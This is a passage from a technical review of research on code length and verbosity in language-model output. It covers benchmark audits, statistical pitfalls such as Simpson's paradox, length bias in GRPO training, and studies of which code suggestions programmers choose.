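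Part of the gap may come from how Orlanski and colleagues built the comparison. They aimed the rules at waste typical of agents and wrote no matching set for the bad habits of human programmers. The repositories also contain different software, since no human developers built the same 36 projects. Duplicated code isn't always waste, either. The Transformers library, one of the few repositories above the agents' mean, scored 0.451 because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. Maintainers can have good reasons to keep such files independent. Orlanski and colleagues didn't check whether the lines they counted could be removed, whereas Goel and colleagues deleted blocks and reran the tests.

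Still, some of their examples are hard to defend. In a project called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth and last stage, the function had 240 lines. The agent had replaced the standard tool with a hand-written loop that handled seven options, each with its own pair of nearly identical branches. Extra abstraction can pad code, but this code was longer because it lacked a short helper function that would have removed most of the repetition.

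Copying of this kind explains most of the increase over time. Duplication grew by 96% during the projects, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. The extra code didn't make the programs complete. The agents' pass rate on tests for error conditions fell from 80.1% to 62.2%, though the specifications were also becoming more demanding. But both the share of duplicated lines and the density of wasteful patterns had a negligible correlation with passing the next stage's tests.

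### Redundant checks and hidden errors

Models that omit necessary checks also write unnecessary ones. Orlanski and colleagues cite a study by Abbassi and colleagues in which unnecessary conditionals were among the most common faults in model-written code, alongside redundant steps and duplication. They also give an example from the search tool. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
for path in files:
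    rules = rules_for(path)
    if not rules:
        continue
    text = read(path)
    matches = search(text, rules)
    if not matches:
        continue
    found.extend(matches)
```

If `search` always returns a list, the second check does nothing useful, because extending a list with an empty list leaves it unchanged. The researchers consider both checks verbose, but the first avoids reading a file that no rule applies to, which saves time and could prevent an error if the file is unreadable.

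The checked average function uses the same construction, `if not readings`, to prevent a division by zero. So the same line can be essential, mildly useful or redundant, depending on what follows it. Neither a pattern-matching rule nor a count of conditions can reliably distinguish these cases. The count that Li, He and colleagues used would give the redundant check as much credit as the essential one.

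Handlers that hide errors, like the one in the commented average function, are worse than redundant checks, but these audits give little evidence of how common they are. Li, He and colleagues found handlers of any kind in 1–3% of the models' Java functions and 2–3% of the developers', so handlers that hide errors must be rare in that sample. But the functions were short and the models small, so the result may not hold for agents that build whole programs. Orlanski and colleagues give no separate figure for such handlers. A program that hides an error could fail their tests for error conditions, but so could one that never checks for the error.

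### Why some audits find shorter code

The contest programs in *PROBE* appear to contradict the view that generated code is bloated. Nogueira and colleagues compared the models' correct programs with correct human submissions to the same problems. The models' programs were substantially shorter in Rust and somewhat less so in C++ and Java. In C they were moderately shorter for every model except GPT-4.1-mini, which roughly matched the human submissions. The gap was smallest overall in Python, where most models wrote programs at least as complex as the human ones.

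The published scores make it hard to tell how much shorter the programs were. For each problem, the researchers squared the difference between the model's average line count and the human average, divided the square by the human average, and converted the result to a score between −1 and 1. The sign shows whether the model's programs were shorter or longer, but the same percentage difference gives a score further from zero when the human average is higher. A program 10% shorter than the human average scores 0.10 if that average is ten lines and 0.39 if it is fifty.

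*Beyond Passing Tests* cites similar evidence from another study, in which models wrote code that was "shorter yet more complicated" than reference solutions. In *PROBE*, by contrast, the shorter programs were generally simpler. The agents that Goel and colleagues studied also typically changed fewer lines than the developers, counting only code. So generated code can be shorter than human code for the same task.

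The results are compatible because the audits compare different things.

| Audit | Task | Human reference | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, He and colleagues | one function in an existing Java project | the developer's own function | number of distinct conditions |
| Nogueira and colleagues | one complete contest program | accepted submissions to the same problem | lines in correct programs |
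| Orlanski and colleagues | a project that grows in stages | repositories of unrelated software | share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated |

A short program can have a high share of redundant lines. If a contestant writes 50 lines, 10 of them redundant, and a model writes 40 lines, 16 of them redundant, the model's program is shorter but twice as verbose by the definition in *SlopCodeBench*.

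The choice of human reference also matters, because contestants write for a deadline and never have to maintain their programs, which may therefore be longer than necessary. Nogueira and colleagues found unused functions and defensive code in some of the human submissions, even after removing the most extreme outliers for complexity. They also suggest that contestants may write Python more carefully because it runs slowly, which might explain why the models' advantage disappears in Python.

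Contest problems also require fewer checks. The problem statement fixes the format and range of the input, so if there is always at least one temperature reading, a program can be complete without handling an empty list. The Java functions that Li, He and colleagues studied come from real projects, where other code may pass in a null, so leaving out checks to keep a function short can be a fault.

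Task size probably explains only part of the gap in verbosity between agents and repositories. Growing projects give agents more code to copy, but Orlanski and colleagues found that verbosity rose by only 0.0144 per stage on average. Over a typical project of five or six stages, that comes to about 0.06, compared with a gap of 0.25. On those figures, most of the gap was already there in the first version. The first versions were complete command-line tools or services, however, so the result doesn't carry over to single functions.

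### What the audits leave out

None of these audits records anyone choosing between two answers. They compare model code with human code, whereas a preference pair usually contains two answers from models. If both answers lack the same null check, the extra length of one must come from something else. Even when only the longer answer has the check, a programmer might pick it for its comments or tidy layout without noticing the check, and an audit of the code would not reveal the reason.

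The same limit applies to signs of dislike. Orlanski and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers routinely removed unnecessary methods from agents' code. These removals are good evidence that the reviewers found the methods useless, but they were editing one submission at a time and might still have chosen it over a shorter one.

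## Whether longer programs pass more tests

Hidden tests let us judge length without relying on anyone's opinion. If the extra lines in a program are usually necessary, longer programs should pass more often. Two teams have compared the lengths of passing and failing programs, and their results seem to conflict. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, found that passing programs were longer on average. Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, found that failing programs were longer at every level of difficulty.

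Both teams used LiveCodeBench, so different tasks are unlikely to be the reason. The benchmark has 1,055 tasks, mostly short programming-contest problems, which its developers label Easy, Medium or Hard. The teams did study different models and group the programs differently.

### Two comparisons on one benchmark

Huang and colleagues studied 65,663 Python programs from LiveCodeBench's public archive, which has ten attempts per task. They took the first attempt by each of 73 models and filtered the results. They then recorded whether each program passed the benchmark's tests and counted its lines with Radon. Passing programs tended to be longer than failing ones, with somewhat more comments and blank lines. Models that solved more tasks also tended to write longer programs. The researchers suggest that some failing programs are short because the model left out part of the solution, and they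 warn against concluding that longer code is better in itself.

Tian and Zhang studied five older models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. They compared passing programs with failing ones within each difficulty level.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, passing | 294 | 475 | 400 | 390 |
| Average length, failing | 418 | 664 | 784 | 622 |

Failing programs were about 40% longer than passing ones on Easy and Medium tasks, and almost twice as long on Hard tasks. The table doesn't give a unit for length, but the researchers also found that failing code was longer when they counted characters, words and lines. The overall figures average the three levels equally, so the Hard programs that passed count as much as the Easy ones, even if there were few of them.

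### How pooling can reverse a comparison

Suppose a strong model and a weak one each attempt the same 100 tasks. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Result | Programs | Average SLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | pass | 70 | 40 |
| Strong | fail | 30 | 46 |
| Weak | pass | 10 | 20 |
| Weak | fail | 90 | 24 |
| Both together | pass | 80 | 37.5 |
| Both together | fail | 120 | 29.5 |

Each model's failing programs are longer than its passing ones. But across both models combined, passing programs are eight lines longer than failing ones, because most passing programs come from the model that writes long programs. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

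Task difficulty has the opposite effect on a pooled comparison. If a model writes 12 lines for every Easy task and 40 for every Hard task, and passes 90 of 100 Easy tasks but only 30 of 100 Hard ones, its passing programs average 19 lines and its failing programs 36.5. Someone who saw only those averages might conclude that brevity helps, although passing and failing programs are the same length at each difficulty level.

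Model strength can explain why Huang and colleagues found that passing programs were longer, though difficulty can't. The 73 models they studied varied widely in accuracy, and the more accurate ones generally wrote more lines, so a comparison that pools programs from all the models partly reflects which models wrote the passing ones.

### The same data, one model at a time

Huang and colleagues also publish average program lengths for ten models, the most accurate from each of ten organisations. They give one average for all of a model's programs and another for only those that passed. They don't use these averages to compare passing and failing programs, but if a model's passing programs are shorter on average than all its programs, its failing programs must be longer on average.

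| Average SLOC | Medium, all | Medium, passing | Hard, all | Hard, passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 22.25 | 21.84 | 36.64 | 35.90 |
| Kimi-k1.6 | 24.07 | 23.44 | 43.64 | 42.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 24.99 | 23.91 | 47.83 | 42.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.28 | 23.43 | 46.25 | 38.72 |
| Grok-3-Mini (high) | 25.47 | 24.72 | 45.32 | 45.87 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 27.15 | 26.17 | 49.66 | 46.68 |
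| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 27.46 | 26.17 | 46.21 | 43.61 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 26.74 | 25.54 | 43.87 | 41.05 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 18.86 | 18.14 | 30.16 | 27.28 |
| Mistral-Large | 19.21 | 18.09 | 25.72 | 32.31 |

Passing programs were shorter on average than failing ones for all ten models on Medium tasks and for eight of the ten on Hard tasks. On Easy tasks, the two averages never differed by as much as half a line. Within these models, then, failing programs were usually longer, as Tian and Zhang also found.

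The table understates the difference between passing and failing programs, because the average for all programs includes the passing ones. If DeepSeek-R1 had passed half of its Hard tasks, for example, its failing programs would have averaged about 53.6 lines, compared with 42.1 for the passing ones.

SLOC is a safer measure here than total lines, because the published totals look inconsistent. For o3 on Hard tasks, the total falls from 66.36 lines for all programs to 54.86 for passing ones, but the sum of source lines, comments and blank lines falls by only about half a line.

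Of the two exceptions, the difference for Grok-3-Mini is only about half a line. Mistral-Large's passing programs were 6.6 lines longer than its average, so its failing programs must have been especially short. It probably solved the easier Hard tasks, which would normally make its passing programs shorter. Their greater length suggests that many of its failed attempts left out something necessary. But the average length of its passing programs may rest on few programs, since Huang and colleagues note that less accurate models contribute fewer passing programs on harder tasks.

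The ten models are also the best from their organisations. Unfinished programs may be more common among the other 63, which would help explain the pooled result. But weak models' failing programs aren't always short. The models Tian and Zhang tested solved 1.1% to 11.9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, and their failing programs were long.

### Difficulty within "Hard"

The "Hard" tasks in these comparisons vary in difficulty, and a model will tend to solve the easier ones. If those need shorter programs, its passing programs will be shorter even when length has no effect on whether a program passes. The comparisons therefore don't show that writing more code makes a program fail.

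In Tian and Zhang's figures, passing programs were shorter on Hard tasks (400) than on Medium ones (475), while failing programs got longer as difficulty increased. Hard tasks don't generally need less code than Medium tasks, so the few that the models solved probably had unusually short solutions. Few Hard programs can have passed, because the pass rates imply only about 330 passing programs among some 5,300 attempts at all three levels.

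Results on other benchmarks also show how closely length follows difficulty. In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested seven models on three benchmarks, including 600 problems from APPS+, a collection drawn from contest and practice sites. Their figures for APPS+ are below.

| APPS+ level | Average lines in the reference solution | Average pass rate |
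|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 10.3 | 44.4% |
| Interview | 27.4 | 21.5% |
| Competition | 33.7 | 9.4% |

*Idea First, Code Later* (2026) analyzed models individually on 83 competitive-programming problems and found that several models' programs were less likely to pass when they had more lines. The paper attributes this mainly to problem difficulty rather than to any harm from verbosity. On LiveCodeBench, *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found that tasks that more models failed also had longer and more complex code. Individual measures, including length, accounted for up to 32% of the variation in failure rates.

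That link almost disappeared on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python tasks. Huang and colleagues saw a similar change when they repeated their analysis on HumanEval with the 29 models that were still available. More accurate models were less likely to write much longer code there, and their programs stood out more for having fewer warnings and errors from code-checking tools. One likely reason is that HumanEval's reference solutions average only 11.3 lines, so a failed attempt can't be much shorter and a stronger model has little to add.

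At the other extreme, *ProgramBench* (2026) had models rebuild whole existing programs from scratch in 1,800 runs. Higher-scoring solutions tended to contain more code, and those that passed over 75% of the tests mostly had between about 200 and 10,000 lines. The shortest solutions at each score got longer as scores rose, which fits the idea that a program needs a minimum amount of code to do everything required. Above that minimum, extra lines didn't guarantee a high score, and solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests were still consistently shorter than the original software. An unfinished program is therefore easy to detect by its length when the task is large, but much harder when a complete answer takes 12 lines.

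### Comments in failing code

Dou and colleagues also found that incorrect code generally had more comments. On HumanEval+, the difference was clearest for Claude 3 and DeepSeek-Coder, whose incorrect programs also varied more in their number of comments. On APPS+, incorrect programs tended to have a higher median number of comments.

They suggest that models may have learned from training data in which difficult problems come with more comments, or may add explanation when they are uncertain about the code. In either case, comments would be a sign of difficulty or uncertainty, and deleting them would not necessarily help.

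This appears to contradict the pooled LiveCodeBench result, in which passing programs had somewhat more comments, but a pooled average depends heavily on which models it includes. On Hard tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 17.42 comment lines per program and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.04.

The result again changes when each model is considered separately. In Huang and colleagues' tables, seven of the ten models averaged at least one comment line on Hard tasks. For five of those seven, passing programs had fewer comments than the model's overall average. The average fell from 6.12 to 3.87 for Qwen3, from 4.21 to 2.63 for Kimi, and from 2.47 to 1.31 for Mistral-Large, but barely changed for Gemini and Claude. The other two, o3 and Grok-3-Mini, had slightly more comments in their passing programs. The 2024 finding therefore holds fairly well for newer models, with the same qualification about difficulty.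 An evaluator who treats heavy commenting as evidence of care may sometimes favor the weaker program.

### Two reasons wrong answers might be long

Apart from difficulty, length itself may cause errors. Tian and Zhang propose a mechanism they call attention dilution. A language model weighs the preceding text when it chooses each token, and they found that the user's request received a smaller share of this weight as the program grew. A model writing a long program would then be more likely to miss a requirement.

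Their remedy, Selective Prompt Anchoring, calculates the model's scores for the next token twice, once with the request visible and once with it masked. It then enlarges the difference between the two sets of scores to increase the request's influence. This raised one model's pass rate on HumanEval by 12.9 percentage points, but the average gain on LiveCodeBench was 1.9 points. On HumanEval, the gain averaged 1.1 points for the shortest third of requests and 11.7 points for the longest third.

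These results are good evidence that the models were neglecting parts of the request. They are weaker evidence that long programs fail because of their length, since the experiment changed the influence of the request, not the length of the program. The tasks with long requests also had more room for improvement, because the models originally passed only 30.8% of them, compared with 74.3% of the tasks with short requests.

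Another explanation concerns training. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same question and an automatic check gives each a reward, such as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Each answer's *advantage* measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes tokens more likely if they come from answers with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from answers with a negative one. But GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token's weight is roughly the advantage divided by the number of tokens in the answer.

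Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this division lengthens wrong answers. If two wrong answers of 200 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.005 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. The long answer is therefore discouraged only a fifth as strongly per token. For correct answers the effect is reversed, so training favours short ones.

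To test this, the researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by length or standard deviation. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after rewards stopped rising quickly. Dr. GRPO made incorrect responses substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. The researchers also found the division by length in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older training method, so the effect may not be limited to GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with results from a simpler form of training, in which models trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones.

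Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within each GRPO update, so the bias matters little there, though it matters more in GSPO, a related method. *R²PO* (2026) measured answer lengths on 100 school mathematics problems. Before GRPO training, the model's incorrect answers averaged 281 tokens and its correct ones 212. After 100 steps, the averages were 295 and 212. Most of the difference therefore existed before training, although 100 steps is early and the effect could grow.

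These results all come from mathematics experiments and cover whole responses, including the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The SLOC figures for LiveCodeBench count only the program, and a model could reason longer when it is wrong but still return a program of the usual size. GRPO also can't explain the long failing programs that Tian and Zhang found, because the models they studied came out before GRPO. It may have affected some of the newer models on LiveCodeBench, but showing this would require measuring their code's length before and after training.

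### Several attempts at the same task

The cleanest observational design compares several programs written by one model for one task, some of which pass and some of which fail. Model strength and task difficulty are then the same for every program in the comparison. With many tasks and models, a researcher can fit a regression such as

$$\text{pass} = \text{task effect} + \text{model effect} + \beta \cdot \text{length} + \text{error}$$

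where *pass* is 1 or 0. The task effect absorbs whatever makes a task easy or hard, including differences within "Hard", and the model effect absorbs each model's general ability. The coefficient β then shows whether longer attempts pass more or less often than the task and model would predict.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) uses a regression of this kind to study whether models write better programs when they first reason through the problem themselves. An extra 1,000 tokens of this reasoning changed the chance of a correct program by just 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.3. The researchers chose this design because harder problems may lead to both more reasoning and more errors, a confound that also affects comparisons of code length.

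*The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) also compares solutions to the same problem, using mathematics questions and LiveCodeBench. It reports a large improvement from choosing the shorter of two solutions. Length here includes the reasoning, and even when both solutions were correct, the longer one more often had a higher density of words that express uncertainty. The method may therefore work by avoiding attempts in which the model was unsure, regardless of the final program's length.

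Reasoning length is a poor substitute for code length. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) ran Qwen3-32B on MBPP Pro, a set of Python tasks, with and without reasoning. Reasoning used a median of more than 2,000 tokens per task, but the pass rate rose only from 68.1% to 69.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Across the four reasoning models in the study, longer reasoning wasn't consistently associated with higher accuracy.

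The LiveCodeBench archive already contains the data for a direct test of code length, with ten attempts by each model at each task. Huang and colleagues used only the first attempt. For each task on which a model had both passes and failures, someone could compare the SLOC of the passing and failing programs. Tasks on which all ten attempts passed or all ten failed would not affect the estimate.

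Even this comparison wouldn't establish that length causes failure. A model that starts with the wrong approach may add special cases to try to fix it, and the program would then be long because the approach was wrong. To test whether length itself matters, researchers have to change a program's length and run the tests again. The nearest example so far is RobGen, whose added conditions brought at best a small gain in tasks passed.

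### Tests reward only the cases they exercise

Every comparison in this section depends on which programs the tests accept. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, found that adding test cases lowered the score of every model, including strong ones such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. EvalPlus had already shown the same effect on HumanEval. Some programs counted as passing would therefore fail more thorough tests, and moving them to the failing group could change the average length of both groups.

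Results for the three versions of the temperature function, with 2, 4 and 10 source lines, can depend heavily on a single test. The table shows the results for a test of ordinary readings, then the results after adding a test with an empty list.

| Behaviour the added test requires | Versions that pass | Average SLOC, passing | Average SLOC, failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added test | all three | 5.3 | none fail |
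| Any error | brief, checked | 3 | 10 |
| A ValueError | checked | 4 | 6 |
| A result of 0 | commented | 10 | 3 |

The functions are the same in every row, but passing programs are shorter in two rows and longer in another. If the tests never include an empty list, checking for one adds two lines without improving the result. Contest problems often rule out such inputs, so LiveCodeBench is poorly suited to measuring the benefits of defensive code.

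## Which answers programmers choose

Hidden tests don't measure comments, clear names or explanations, which make an answer longer but can also make it more useful. A programmer choosing between two answers can give credit for them, but may also miss a bug that a test would catch, or mistake a long answer for a careful one. So to interpret a choice of the longer answer, we need to know whether both answers were correct and, if not, whether the programmer could have noticed.

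### Seven seconds in the editor

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the choices programmers made while working on their own code. Copilot Arena is an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When the programmer pauses, it shows two suggested continuations of the code, one above the other, from two unnamed models. Inserting either suggestion counts as a vote for it, but the programmer can also ignore both and keep typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

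Longer suggestions won more often than the strengths of the two models would predict. To estimate this effect, Chi and colleagues added two features to the Bradley-Terry model, as style control does: the difference in length between the suggestions and the difference in latency, the time each model took to respond. The coefficient for length was 0.21, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.32.

The practical size of this effect depends on how the researchers scaled length, which they describe only as a normalised difference. If they only divided the difference by the combined length, a suggestion twice as long as one from an equally strong model would win just under 52% of the time. If they also rescaled the result so that one unit is a standard deviation, a suggestion one standard deviation longer would win about 55% of the time.

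Either figure is sizable given how close the models were. After the adjustment, the best and worst of the ten differed by 0.23, so one unit of extra length made nearly as much difference as replacing the worst model with the best. Still, adjusting for length and latency hardly changed the ranking. A few models in the middle swapped places, but none moved between the three broad tiers, so no model seems to have owed its tier to writing longer suggestions.

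Users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time, so position mattered far more than length. The extension ordered suggestions randomly, so position can't explain why longer ones won, but it does make the length coefficient smaller. In a logistic model, a small effect changes a probability *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at an even split but only 0.12 at 86%. The regression has no term for position, so if all users favor the top suggestion to the same degree, the coefficients are about half what they would be with that term included.

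Suggestions from slower models did slightly worse, with a latency coefficient of −0.17 and an interval from −0.33 to 0.00. But the extension shows the two suggestions only when both are ready, so users couldn't tell which model had been slower. The result is therefore either chance or a sign that slower suggestions differed in some other way. The length coefficient could likewise reflect something other than length itself, such as longer suggestions more often completing the task.

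Programmers using autocomplete have good reason to prefer a longer suggestion when it completes more of the code they want. Suppose a programmer has typed the first line of the temperature function. One model suggests only the line that divides the sum by the count, and the other also includes the check for an empty list before it. If the programmer wants the check, the longer suggestion saves two lines of typing. The extension limits suggestions to 20 lines by default, so these votes provide little evidence about preferences for long programs or the prose around them.

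The voters had limited means of detecting errors. They took a median of seven seconds to vote, which is enough to read a few lines but not to test them. The median was six seconds when they chose the top suggestion and nine when they chose the bottom one. Those who chose the bottom one took longer when the two suggestions were more alike, so they were probably comparing them. But the voters knew what they were trying to write, and could judge better than an outsider whether a suggestion fitted their file.

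Chi and colleagues also compared their ranking of models with three benchmarks that mostly score models by running tests or checking answers. The rank correlations were all 0.10 or lower, compared with 0.62 for the ranking based on votes on coding requests in Chatbot Arena. Each comparison included at most ten models, so these figures are rough, and the benchmark tasks differ from those in people's editors. Still, the low correlations suggest that votes reflect something other than correctness. The researchers see this partly as a strength, since a slightly wrong suggestion can be useful to someone who will edit it anyway.

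The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions, and well under 1% of them ended in a vote. The length coefficient therefore describes only cases where the programmer found at least one suggestion worth accepting. It also averages over very different kinds of work. Win rates between pairs of models shifted substantially in 28 of 90 comparisons when the researchers contrasted website and server code with algorithm problems, but in only six when they contrasted Python with other languages. The value of a longer suggestion may also vary by task.

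### Voting after running the code

Voting in *BigCodeArena* works much as in Chatbot Arena, but the website also runs each model's program and displays the result beside the code. Voters can click through a web page, play a game or edit the program and run it again. They then choose one answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. The researchers collected more than 14,000 conversations and based their ranking on 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and involved running code.

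In one example, the request was for a photo gallery that adapts to the size of the screen. Both models wrote code that looked reasonable, but only one page displayed a working grid of images. Someone comparing the source code would have had to work out how a browser would display it. A voter who can't run the code has more reason to rely on length, which is visible immediately.

The researchers tested how much running the code matters by asking 15 language models to predict the votes, once from the code alone and once with the output or screenshots as well. Thirteen predicted the votes better when they had the results. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Two versions of InternVL3 did worse, perhaps because they handled the screenshots badly, and the larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The overall gain suggests that people voted partly on behaviour that is hard to see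 in the code.

To check the quality of the votes, two experts with more than five years' experience rejudged 470 of the conversations without knowing how the original voters had chosen. They had to run every program and decide within ten minutes.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert and original voters | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Second expert and original voters | 86.0% | 0.72 |
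| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |

The experts agreed with the original voters about as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the votes weren't careless. It doesn't rule out length bias, though, because the agreement could be the same if the voters and both experts liked long answers for their own sake.

Most of the remaining disagreements were over pairs in which both programs ran but handled inputs, error messages or the steps of an interaction differently. Extra lines of code often handle these things. Experienced programmers who had run both programs could still disagree about which handled them better, so a difference in completeness doesn't always produce a clear winner.

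A voter who runs a program also sees only the behavior they test. The three versions of the temperature function give the same results on ordinary readings, and on an empty list the dangerous commented version may look the most robust because it is the only one that doesn't stop with an error. Voters also usually tested only briefly, and 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions in which people used a running interface lasted 30 seconds or less.

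The kinds of request also matter. Web design made up 36.1% of them and games 16.0%. In both, extra code often adds something users can see, such as a button, animation or level. The researchers read through the conversations and noticed that most users asked for more features in later turns. One user who had received an event planner complained that it looked boring and asked for emojis, graphics and brighter colours. An answer that makes all these changes will probably be longer, and a user who chooses it is choosing the answer that did what they asked.

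The website instructs the models to explain every solution, put the whole program in a single file, and include example test cases in command-line programs. Voters therefore could rarely compare bare code with explained code, which also limits what the votes can show about prose. The Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking has no term for length, so the ranking doesn't separate a model's ability from any advantage it gained by writing more.

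If running code makes votes depend more on correctness, the resulting ranking should agree better with test results. There is weak evidence that it does. The *BigCodeArena* ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench, a benchmark that runs tests on Python programs, while the Copilot Arena ranking had no more than 0.10. But each study ranked only ten models, and they covered different models and tasks, so the gap could easily have arisen even if running the code had no effect.

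### Comments on a working solution

Votes in working tools can't show which part of a longer answer attracted the programmer. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, isolated the effect of comments by varying whether a suggested program had them. They recruited online participants with JavaScript experience and kept 173 after excluding those who appeared to have sought outside help or made little effort.

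Each participant first spent up to ten minutes on one of five problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise. They then received one prepared solution written by GPT-4 and had another chance to work on the problem. Half of the prepared solutions had comments. Participants could copy the solution, borrow parts of it or ignore it, and they could run their code against ten hidden tests and any tests of their own.

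The researchers measured adoption by comparing each participant's final program with the suggested one, instead of asking participants what they thought of the suggestion. They counted identical lines and used a plagiarism detector that compares the programs' structure even when variable names differ. They calculated two percentages for each method.

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Share of the participant's program that matches the suggestion | how much of the final program could have come from the model |
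| Share of the suggestion that matches the participant's program | how much of the model's program the participant could have used |

If a participant submits 20 lines and 10 of them match a 12-line suggestion, the matching lines make up 50% of the submission and 83% of the suggestion. The researchers combined the four resulting percentages into one score. None of the measures counts comments, so the length that comments add to a copied solution doesn't raise the score.

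Li, Treude and Turel found that comments had a statistically significant influence on adoption whatever the participant's expertise. They had expected comments to increase adoption, but to matter less to experienced programmers, who should need less help to understand the code. However, half of the participants had three years of programming experience or less, and three-quarters had five or less, so the result may not hold for senior engineers.

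Correctness can't explain the difference, because every suggested solution passed all of LeetCode's tests. Participants could also run the suggestions to check them. This setup controls for correctness much better than a vote in an editor does.

The two versions of each program are not quite a counterfactual pair, though. The researchers prompted GPT-4 separately for a version with "meaningful comments" and one without any, so the code itself may differ. If the commented version happened to use a more familiar method, people might have adopted it for that reason. They might also have written similar code before seeing it, which would raise the similarity score too. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because everyone who received a particular version saw the same program. With five problems, such differences can average out over only five pairs of programs.

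Even if participants adopted code entirely because of its comments, that wouldn't necessarily be a bias. A participant with a few minutes to fix a program needs to understand the suggestion, and comments can help. Li, Treude and Turel cite an experiment by Takang and colleagues in which comments improved people's understanding of programs. They also cite one by Nurvitadhi and colleagues in which comments on individual methods helped but comments on whole classes had no significant effect.

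They also cite Börstler and Paech, who found that comments made code seem more readable whether or not the comments were good. This is closer to bias, because a programmer who responds this way would give the seven comments in the commented average function the same credit as seven useful ones. The adoption experiment can't show whether bad comments would have had the same effect, because GPT-4 was told to write meaningful ones.

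### Experts who know what differs

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues asked 73 programmers with computer science degrees to rate 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one of four properties.

| Property | How the researchers measure it | Where the two versions come from |
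|---|---|---|
| Commenting | comment lines divided by all lines | an existing program and a model's rewrite of it |
| Modularity | functions and modules divided by all lines | an existing program and a model's rewrite of it |
| Complexity | how running time and memory grow with the input | two programs written by people |
| Readability | a combined score from features such as comments, line length and loops | two programs written by people |

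The commenting pairs come closest to the counterfactual pairs needed to test for length bias. To create them, Mokhova and colleagues took programs with few comments and had CodeGemma-7B, a small coding model, produce heavily commented versions. The share of comment lines was on average 26 percentage points higher in the new versions, roughly the effect of adding three or four comment lines to a ten-line function that had none.

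The researchers then ran the programs rewritten for commenting and modularity to compare them with the originals. About 14% produced different output, but a manual review traced the differences to random test values and minor formatting, so behaviour was close to equal. The main weakness is that a model always wrote the more heavily commented version, so a rater who disliked the model's style could appear to dislike comments. The researchers reviewed the rewrites by hand to reduce this problem.

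Equal behaviour doesn't mean that both programs are correct. One of the published examples calculates Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Without its comments, it is essentially this:

```python
def fibonacci(n):
    if n < 0:
        print("Incorrect input")
    elif n == 1:
        return 0
    elif n == 2:
        return 1
    else:
        return fibonacci(n - 1) + fibonacci(n - 2)
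```

The function rejects negative numbers but doesn't handle zero. If `n` is 0, it calls itself with −1 and −2, prints the warning twice, and crashes because neither call returns a value to add. The heavily commented version explains each branch but has the same bug. A rater could reasonably prefer either version for its comments, and the study wouldn't show whether the rater had noticed the bug.

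The raters had little time to look for errors. In a pilot, people took about an hour to rate 90 pairs, or about 40 seconds per pair. They also weren't looking for errors, because they were asked which program they would choose in their daily work. The page labelled one program "Use minimal commenting" and the other "Use extensive commenting", so the raters could see how the two differed.

A programmer who reads these labels can apply a general opinion about comments without examining the code. The ratings therefore measure conscious preferences and can't be used to detect an unnoticed bias toward code that looks more substantial.

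Three people rated each pair of programs on a scale from 0, a strong preference for the first, to 5, a strong preference for the second, with no neutral point. The researchers measured disagreement by averaging the differences between every two ratings. In the Fibonacci example, one rater gave a 5 and the other two each gave a 1. The differences are 4, 4 and 0, so the disagreement score is 2.67.

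Experts disagreed most about commenting, with an average disagreement of 1.93, almost the same as the 1.94 expected if people picked points on the scale at random. Modularity came next at 1.81, followed by complexity at 1.67 and readability at 1.49. Commenting and modularity are also the two properties that most obviously affect an answer's length.

Preferences can be unevenly split even when the disagreement score is high. The score would be about 1.92 if 74% of ratings strongly favoured extensive comments and 26% strongly favoured minimal ones, or if those percentages were reversed. But a high score does show that labelling one program "better" would hide a lot of genuine disagreement. A reward model trained on such labels would learn the preferences of the majority, or of whoever happened to rate each pair.

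Some of this disagreement probably reflects the work that people do. Before collecting the ratings, Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 software engineers, who agreed on average that project or company requirements influence all four properties. Someone maintaining a library for strangers may want a comment on every function, while someone who reads the same file every day may find those comments a nuisance. Both can be right about their own work without reacting to length.

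### Models given the same pairs

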